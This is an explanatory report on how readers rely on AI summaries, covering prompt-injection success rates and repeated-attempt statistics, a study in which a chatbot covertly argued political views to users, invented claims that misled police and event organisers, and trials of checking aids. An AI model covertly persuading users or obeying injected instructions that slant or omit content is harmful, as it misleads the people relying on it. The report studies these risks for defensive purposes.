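The number of attacks that reach the reader depends first on how well the AI system resists them, and developers report progress. In its June 2026 system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests, Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither company's statement includes how often attacks still work.

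*INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark of several companies' models, reports that attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs according to an AI judge, and 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check. These runs had no added defences, and some of the models were old. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4, but only 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. Attacks may succeed less often against a weak model partly because it fails to carry out the attacker's task.

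An attack's chance of success depends on the number of attempts as well as the model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack in Gray Swan's tests got past that late-2025 model 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some of the model's defences apparently held however often the attacker tried. But an attacker who can test attacks in private needs to publish only the version that works, so the single-attempt rate could greatly understate the risk to readers of that page.

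Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Gray Swan test that replays 85 recorded agent sessions with an attack inserted. Gray Swan trained the attacking system against Claude models, so it may be less effective against other companies' models. The sessions come from coding and personal assistants, and an attack succeeds if it achieves its assigned aim within one turn. The test is therefore better evidence of how often attacks hijack an agent's actions than of how often summaries omit important details, such as a fee.

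As a rough illustration, suppose that an attack works 19.6% of the time and that people notice 8.6% of the attacks that work. Then 17.9% of attempts succeed unnoticed. An alert that raised the share people notice to 25% would reduce this to 14.7%, while halving the attack's success rate would reduce it to 9.0%. The rates come from studies of different attacks, but they suggest that readers would gain more from models that are harder to manipulate than from better warnings.

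Microsoft says that in its own products it filters out known attack patterns, tries to keep the user's instructions separate from outside content, lets users inspect and delete stored memories, and monitors for new attack methods. Inspecting stored memories takes a user a minute or two, so it is one of the quicker checks available.

Filters have to work on the real web, where harmless pages vastly outnumber harmful ones. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested how well 16 models detect injections, using pairs of pages that differed only in whether they contained one. More than 32,000 of the pairs used real injections found on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. These are strong evidence that people attempt such attacks outside laboratories, but they don't show what share of pages contain an injection. Even leading models raised many false alarms. A specialised detector was faster,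 cheaper and more accurate overall.

According to *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved". A filter that looks for instructions also won't catch a slanted article, which contains only claims. To guard against planted sources, the system has to judge whether to believe a source, which is difficult for people too.

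### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The largest test of covert influence in everyday chatbot use found very little. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had registered voters in three American states use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

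The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also treated answers to one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as votes. On that measure, eight weeks of covert arguments shifted support by 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. In the covert group, 40% of people never saw the message, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings were no more persuaded than those with the fewest, even though the chatbot tried to persuade them in more than twice as many conversations. The mentions were also short,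 at a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect minutes later, while many people had last encountered the covert message weeks before. Among people whose conversations gave an opening for the covert message in the final 24 hours, its effect was about 0.1 standard deviations, still less than a third of the open effect. Who fell into this subgroup depended on what people chose to talk about, so the figure is only suggestive.

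People in the covert group were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. But they trusted it about as much as the others did and used it about as often.

These results are reassuring about the kind of influence sought by the companies Microsoft described, at least in politics. Velez and colleagues had complete control of the chatbot's instructions and still had almost no effect, so an outsider with one line in an assistant's memory would probably struggle to change anyone's politics. Choosing invoicing software is different because many people have no existing opinion and will take the first sensible suggestion.

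The experiment by Velez and colleagues is less reassuring about summaries. Its chatbot slipped an argument into conversations about something else, but a person who asks for a summary of the case for basic income has raised the subject herself, and the whole answer could be slanted. In the search experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, one-sided health summaries moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, much closer to the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues say that drawing on biased sources could have larger effects than they found.

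Many manipulated summaries could mislead readers without changing their opinions. If a hidden instruction keeps an exit fee out of a lease summary, a tenant who had no expectation either way may not learn about the fee.

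## Cases in which institutions relied on wrong summaries

Ordinary errors in a summary can mislead a hospital or a police force, even when no attacker is involved. These errors can get past several people whose job is to catch them, especially if those people are short of time or already believe the summary's claims.

### Doctors editing AI drafts

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes an account of the stay, which other doctors may later read instead of the full record. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI tool that drafts these accounts at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. The study compared the AI's drafts for 100 admissions from December 2023 with the accounts that doctors had written at the time.

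Ten residents (doctors in training) edited the texts without knowing who had written them. They had ten minutes to look through a patient's record, then three minutes to improve each text. On average, they changed 31.5% of an AI draft and 44.8% of a doctor's version. Eight senior doctors (attending physicians) then compared the edited texts in pairs. They judged that the doctor's version had fewer invented or wrong statements in 52 of 200 comparisons and that the AI version had fewer in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129.

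The study is weak evidence that the residents trusted the AI's polished prose and let its errors through, though *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review reports that the results raised this concern. Residents deleted about as much from the AI drafts as from the doctors' versions, at 396 and 422 characters on average. Nearly all the difference in editing came from what they added, and the AI drafts may have needed fewer additions because they already covered more of the stay.

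The attending physicians also saw only the edited texts. If the AI drafts started with more errors, residents could have caught the same share of errors in both kinds of text and still left more in the AI versions. The tool's design was a likely source of errors. Its models could process only a limited amount of text, so the tool condensed individual notes, combined them into daily summaries, and wrote most of its draft from the changes from one day to the next. Small and colleagues report that this method often put events in the wrong order, and that newer models don't need it.

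The researchers did not assess whether the errors could harm patients. They infer that most were minor, because the doctor's version was only slightly better in 43 of the 52 comparisons. That is plausible, but the rating does not measure danger, and a summary with a wrong dose might still be rated only slightly worse. The order of events can also matter a great deal, such as when a doctor needs to know whether a patient's rash appeared before or after they started a new drug.

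The attending physicians rated the AI versions as more complete but found no clear difference in overall quality. A hospital that adopted the tool might therefore get summaries with somewhat more invented statements but fewer gaps. NYU Langone has since linked each fact in a draft to the note it came from.

### A football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The group, which includes the council and the police and advises on public events, acted on the advice of West Midlands Police. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing for another meeting on 24 October.

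The police report relied heavily on disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, compared the report's claims with Dutch records and accounts from Dutch police.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
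| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave the number as 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw innocent people into the river | Somebody threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Someone at the force told the inspectors that the reference to the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft's Copilot. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. But people also made mistakes. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption", and the Dutch commanders said they had mentioned that number only in connection with a match in Paris.

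The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in the report eight days later. Other AI material may have contributed. The police sent the group's chair a letter on 10 October, before the decision, and the Home Affairs Committee found that some of the letter's questionable claims came from an AI search. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, affected the force's advice. Officers who already saw Maccabi fans as the main risk would have found it easy to accept alarming stories about them from an AI search.

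The force had a unit for validating intelligence, but some of the material in the 24 October report did not go through it, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report. The safety advisory group did not challenge the police account, although the events in Amsterdam were on public record. Once somebody had copied Copilot's claims into a police document, its readers had no sign that an AI system had produced them, so they trusted them as claims from the police.

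The errors began to surface on 23 November, when the *Sunday Times* questioned the force's evidence after obtaining a police document and asking the Dutch police about it. Even then, the force took weeks to find out where the match had come from. On 1 December, Guildford told MPs that it came from "social media scraping" and not from AI. On 6 January, he told them that the force did not use AI and that a Google search had produced the error. He corrected this in a letter dated 12 January. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not misled it intentionally, since nobody had told him about the unauthorised use of Copilot.

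The match was a minor detail, but it exposed the use of AI because nobody could defend it as a matter of interpretation. An exaggerated account of a street fight is much easier to defend that way.

*Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (Wood, 2026) reports that Guildford stepped down after the criticism. In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating him, three serving officers and a staff member. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not yet decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

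### A cancelled concert

Ashley MacIsaac is a well-known Canadian fiddler. In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, confronted him with a Google AI summary containing false claims that he had been convicted of sexual assault and other crimes. The community then cancelled his concert. It later apologised to him publicly, according to the Canadian news outlet CKOM.

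The organisers raised the claims with MacIsaac, which was more than many people would have done. But a denial was unlikely to settle the matter, because a guilty man might deny them too. Court records or a news report of a trial would have been a better check, and failing to find any should have made the organisers doubt the summary.

Their decision is still understandable. Ignoring a true warning might have put people in their community at risk, while most of the damage from acting on a false one would fall on MacIsaac. They therefore had reason to count only part of the loss in the formula for when a check is worthwhile.

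MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026, seeking at least $1.5 million. Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* quotes his argument that Google is liable for the "foreseeable republication" that led to the cancellation, meaning that Google should have expected somebody to repeat the summary and act on it. He also argues that the system had a "defective design". A court would have to decide how far Google is responsible for the organisers' choice to believe the summary.

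### German courts on who has to check

On 20 January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam" brought up an AI summary that began with "Yes". It accused the publisher of trapping customers in subscriptions and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. A Munich court found that Google's system had confused the publisher and a related company with other, disreputable firms (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

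The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to the email address they had used and referred the publishers to an online form. A similar summary was still appearing eight days later. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, prohibited Google from repeating most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

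For about two decades, German courts had held search engines liable only after someone notified them of an obvious infringement, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. They reasoned that a search engine merely helps people find what others have written. The Munich court decided that an AI summary is different because it combines material from several pages into new statements. It treated those statements as Google's own content, so Google could not use the legal protections for companies that only host or link to other people's content.

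The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the summaries themselves. There are good practical reasons for the court's position. The summary linked to a law firm's warning as its source, so a reader could have opened the page and looked for the publisher's name. But records of real searches suggest that very few readers would have, and each of them would have had to repeat the same check. Google could compare a summary with its sources once for everyone who sees it, and auditors already use AI models to make thousands of such comparisons.

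The ruling is an interim injunction, a temporary order that a court can issue without a full trial, and Google said in June that it would appeal. In The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, the company describes the errors as "specific and narrow". The official text of the judgment listed no appeal decision by the end of August. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, presents the ruling and another from Berlin a few days later as part of an "emerging debate", so other courts may yet disagree.

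A court in Aachen has already followed the Munich court, in a case about Google's AI Mode that Pfitzer (2026) describes in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*. A doctor learned from a colleague that searches for his name produced a report that he had been suspended and convicted of a crime. The report confused him with a different professor. He wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act, and a lawyer's letter did not help either. On 24 September, less than four weeks after the colleague's discovery, the court banned the statements.

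The Aachen court relied partly on the fact that Google knew about the complaint, so its order is narrower than a rule imposing liability without warning. The court also reasoned that Google could easily have checked the statements by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have identified the statements as false. That check may have worked here, but it is a poor general test because a chatbot can also agree with a wrong objection.

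These rulings give readers little reason to check summaries less. They protect people and companies from false claims about themselves, and neither seems to have depended on proof that any reader believed the summary. But when a tenant misses a fee because of a wrong summary of her lease, the summary has damaged nobody's reputation, and her landlord can presumably still charge the fee. Institutions are also still responsible for what they pass on. In Birmingham, the IOPC is investigating the people who prepared and approved the report.

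### Which errors become cases

The Birmingham case shows that something an AI system made up can get past a researcher, a senior officer, an official committee and a first round of questions from MPs. An experiment with volunteers could hardly reproduce that chain, but a handful of cases can't show how often this happens.

Even a complete list of known cases would be a poor measure of how often institutions act on wrong summaries, because the number of known cases also depends on how many mistakes are discovered. Suppose one hospital acts on 100 wrong summaries and discovers 10 of these mistakes, while another acts on 20 and also discovers 10. Both have ten known cases, although the first has made five times as many mistakes. If the first hospital improved its checks and discovered 20 of its 100 mistakes, its known cases would double even though it had made no more mistakes.

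In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used an AI system to help write 7,545 clinic notes during two months of 2024, and formally evaluated 356 of them (4.7%) for safety problems. The doctors may have corrected mistakes in the other notes as they worked, but the evaluation could not include any they missed there.

The public cases also came to light in similar ways. MacIsaac knew he had no such convictions, the doctor knew his own career, and the Dutch police knew what had happened in Amsterdam. Each could recognise the error without checking the AI system's sources, and each had a reason to object. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent false accusations against identifiable people and underrepresent omissions. If a summary had left out MacIsaac's awards and an organiser had booked another fiddler, he would have lost the work without learning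 why. He might not have learned about the false convictions either if the First Nation had never invited him.

Someone who finds an error may struggle to prove it later, because AI answers change from one search to the next. A second Google search for the Munich publishers' name, six days after the first, produced a summary with different accusations, including billing for phone calls that never took place. Pfitzer advises people to take a screenshot immediately, with the search terms, date and time.

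## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance need to measure how often people reject correct AI answers, as well as how often they accept wrong ones. They should also measure how long people take and how much they trust the AI, since both often change even when accuracy doesn't.

### Making checks cheaper

People have more reason to check a claim when the check is quick, so several teams have tried to make the evidence easier to find. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (*To Believe or Not To Believe*, 2026) had 162 people judge answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or its main finding, and about 30% were wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article. A second saw only the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant,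 and a third saw an explanation from another AI.

| | Full article | Passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
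| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The estimates come from solving two equations, using the figures in the rows above them. If people accepted a share *h* of the right answers and *f* of the wrong ones, they accepted 0.7*h* + 0.3*f* of all answers and judged 0.7*h* + 0.3(1 − *f*) correctly.

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups made very different mistakes. People with AI explanations accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People with passages caught most of the wrong answers but rejected about one right answer in six. If only one answer in ten had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the group with AI explanations would have judged the most answers correctly, about 92%, compared with 89% for the full article and 84% for passages. That group would still have accepted the most wrong answers, so overall accuracy is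 a poor way to choose a checking aid when errors are rare but serious.

The AI explanations may have done badly because the researchers instructed a second AI to justify the answer, while telling participants it would say whether it thought the answer was correct. The second AI sometimes objected anyway. An AI instructed to look for errors might have helped more, so the result is mainly a warning against asking a chatbot to defend a claim.

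Everyone was less accurate on answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to the animal. These answers most resemble summaries, and neither shortcut improved accuracy on them. People with the full article did clearly better than people with AI explanations. They also did better than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues had not planned this comparison as a main test, but they cite an earlier study with consistent results, in which excerpts made checking faster but led people to miss key information.

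Some readers would rather have the source than another summary. *VizCopilot* (2025) studied a workplace chatbot that maps the documents behind its answers. One participant wanted the chatbot to point to "exactly the file that would answer my question".

### Why lower trust may change nothing

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested a system that splits an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims. The system then marks claims in the answer that lack support and claims in the papers that the answer left out.

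At NASA, 26 researchers each edited two AI-written texts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations. PaperTrail lowered their trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7. But they kept about as much of its text: the similarity between draft and final version averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, where 1 means no edits. Nobody scored the accuracy of the final texts. The researchers also found PaperTrail harder to use than ordinary citations.

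Someone who doubts a summary still has to find time to check it. In the earlier example of a ten-minute check, a reader who believes that 2% of summaries contain an error should check once £250 is at stake. If she comes to believe that the rate is 4%, she should check once £125 is at stake. With £50 at stake, she still has no reason to check, although she trusts the summary less than before.

The NASA researchers had about 20 minutes for each text, used a slow system and had little at stake. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

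The measure of reliance may also have missed some careful checking. One participant asked the model questions to verify the text and then made no edits, which counts as full reliance even if the text was right. With only 26 people, the study could easily have missed a modest change in editing.

PaperTrail's list of the claims an answer left out may be incomplete, because it can include only claims that PaperTrail has extracted from the papers. When the researchers tested its extraction method on two existing collections, it found 62% of the listed claims in one and 88% in the other.

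### Directing attention

In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a simpler signal. Their software compared each quotation in an AI's answers with the source, then underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial one or red for a weak one. Of the 84 quotations underlined in yellow or red, 79 were wrong, including 37 that the AI had invented.

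The 26 participants, all creative professionals, developed climate stories both with and without the underlines. They hovered over a citation or quotation 21 times on average with the underlines and 3.5 times without. These averages aren't directly comparable, because 525 of the 555 hovers in the underlined version were over the coloured underlines, which the plain version didn't have. Hovers over ordinary citations fell from about 3.5 to 1.2 per person. Participants opened an average of 2.6 sources with the underlines and 1.8 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The colours did direct attention, though, since participants hovered over each yellow or red underline more often than each green one.

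Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on the same questionnaire on which it had fallen with PaperTrail, probably because about 94% of the quotations were green, whereas PaperTrail drew attention to gaps. A green line shows that the words are in the source, but not that they support the sentence around them. The study did not test whether people's scripts became more accurate.

Showing people the model's own uncertainty has worked less well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw each word shaded according to the probability the model had given it, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could follow links or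 search the web.

None of the displays improved accuracy, which stayed between 62% and 66%, and none clearly changed how long people took or how confident they were in the AI's answers. Shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the increase was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. Scores for each step made people check less. They clicked links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and searched the web less often.

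Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so when warnings are based on the model's confidence, the lack of one can reassure readers about an error. The source of a summary is usually available, so using software to check quotations against it seems a better basis for warnings.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems. The trial compared a permanent disclaimer, shading on uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and some participants became more confident after relying on the advice inappropriately. Martin-Boyle and colleagues note that the shading and the implied answers often slowed people down. These results are a reason to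 be cautious about the alerts about manipulated agents, which researchers tested only on jobs that contained an attack.

### Thinking before the AI answers

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people must think before accepting its answer. The best-known experiment is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right suggestion for three-quarters of the meals. Some designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others prompted people to think first, for example by making them wait for the suggestion.

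| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, but people without any AI still did far better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. When the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without forcing, as roughly estimated from the figures. This suggests that losses on right suggestions cancelled out most of the gains on wrong ones.

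Forcing reduced satisfaction fairly little in this experiment, although researchers often cite it as evidence that people dislike forcing. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64, but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. A bigger problem is that the people who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so designers who rely on a satisfaction survey could choose the wrong design.

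Forcing may also help some people more than others. Participants had to choose which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with. When the AI was wrong, forcing clearly improved these two choices taken together only for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

More recent trials have tested whether people benefit from answering before they see the AI's answer. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem. Those who could answer alone first and then use a chatbot got 67% right in the end, compared with 49% for those who had the chatbot from the start and 33% for those who had no chatbot.

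The chatbot in that experiment was always right, so the researchers couldn't test over-reliance. People who answered first asked it about twice as many questions, which suggests that trying the puzzle showed them they needed help. This is good evidence that answering first can reduce under-reliance. If the chatbot had often been wrong, asking it more questions might have made their answers worse.

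Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, studied a task closer to delegated reading. Their 398 participants wrote an essay on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group could have a chatbot write text for them from the start. Another group's chatbot would guide them but not write for them until they had stated a position and a supporting argument. Everyone then worked without help to judge eight AI-written passages against the same sources. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew conclusions that it didn't justify.

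People who had to think first took 17.4 minutes to judge the passages, compared with 22.2 minutes for people who had the full chatbot from the start, and found a similar share of the flaws. They had spent longer on the essay, so both groups took about 45 minutes in total. The chatbot's wording made up 27% of their essays, compared with 47% for the other group, but they said the writing took more effort.

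The time saved on checking probably came from knowing the sources better. Someone who gets a new document every day would have to do that early work each time. Across all the groups in the study, people recognised only 49% of the flawed passages, even with the source summaries in front of them.

It is less clear whether asking people questions about an AI's work helps. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. Another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

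The question about assumptions led to the least over-reliance, but the difference was statistically clear only when compared with the what-if question, not with no question. Participants still found the what-if question more helpful. Mental workload was similar in all four groups.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that the assumptions group was the *least* accurate. It reversed the order of all four groups and made the tasks with errors look easier than the tasks without them, although people had done worse on the tasks with errors. The simplest explanation is that this analysis accidentally counted wrong judgements as right ones. If so, it supports the question about assumptions, but until somebody checks, the trial is weak evidence either way.

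### What the AI system could disclose

An AI system could also help readers by describing the limits of its own work. Researchers have tested some of these disclosures on people, but not the one that might be easiest to provide.

| What the system could report | Evidence from trials with people |
|---|---|
| What it read and what it couldn't open | None of these trials tested it |
| Key passages in the source's own words | Passages that a search program selected made checks faster |
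| What the summary left out | PaperTrail lowered trust but didn't change reliance |
| Disagreement or inconsistency | Inconsistent explanations went with less over-reliance |
| How sure it is | Results depend on the wording or display |

A statement such as "I read 31 of the 40 pages, and the appendix didn't open" would show readers which parts of the document the summary isn't based on. It would be especially useful after a failed upload, when the system might otherwise invent a summary. The statement should come from the software's record of what it loaded, because the model's own account could also be wrong. This recommendation is based on judgement. Some users may dislike such statements, since one participant in the study of coloured underlines called answers stating that there was too little information "hard stops" and expected a partial answer instead.

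Quotations let a reader find the exact words in the source, but only if the quotations are accurate. In the same study, about 6% of the 1,340 quotations the AI produced were wrong, so software should compare each quotation with the source before displaying it.

Telling readers when sources disagree has been tested only indirectly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when these came with source citations or contained inconsistencies. But those inconsistencies were flaws that readers could notice for themselves. A system that points out disagreements between sources, such as two documents giving different dates, might help more.

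The wording of uncertainty seems to matter. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. Irons and colleagues cite similar research in which first-person hedging lowered trust and raised accuracy. Developers may have to counteract their own training methods to get models to hedge this way. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct.

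### A routine for a forty-page report

The director of a small charity has a 40-page report on replacing her building's heating and an AI summary that makes 20 claims. At two minutes a page, reading the report would take her 80 minutes. The routine below would take about 45. Nobody has tested the routine as a whole, and the times are guesses.

Before opening the summary, she writes down what would change her decision. This borrows from the trials in which people thought first, though none tested such a list. She then ranks the 20 claims by how much harm each would do her if wrong, which takes five minutes in all. She ignores how doubtful the claims sound, because such doubts were a poor guide to errors in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Participants in *VizCopilot* also checked less when a request felt simple, and they often misjudged which requests were simple. Three claims are decisive: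 the total cost, a grant deadline, and that the old radiators can stay.

She spends five minutes checking each of these in the report itself, reading the whole section around the relevant sentence. She doesn't ask the chatbot to justify the claim, because AI explanations led people to accept most of the wrong answers in the trial by Irons and colleagues. In the study by Su and colleagues, people with the sources in front of them still missed half of the flaws, so she asks separately whether the report says this and whether the conclusion follows. These questions match the two kinds of flaw in that study, but the idea that asking them separately helps is only a judgement.

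Next she spends ten minutes looking for exceptions the summary left out. She searches the file for words such as "unless", "except", "provided" and "assumes", then reads the footnotes, the notes under tables and the limitations section. She might find that the radiators can stay only if the charity insulates the walls first. Garre and colleagues found that AI systems miss footnotes and overriding clauses, so they are worth checking, but no trial has tested this method. A word search fails on scanned pages without searchable text, so she has to read those herself.

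Seventeen claims remain. She picks five with a random number generator and checks each for three minutes, about as long as people in the study by Su and colleagues needed per passage. She chooses at random so that she doesn't check only the claims that look suspicious. If three of the 17 were wrong, her sample would include at least one of them about 68% of the time. If she recognises only half of the errors she checks, her chance of finding one falls to about 39%. Five clean checks are therefore weak evidence that the rest is right. If she does find an error, she should stop relying on the summary and read the report.

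She should also read the report if the ranking produces many decisive claims. With ten, the routine would take 80 minutes, as long as reading all forty pages.
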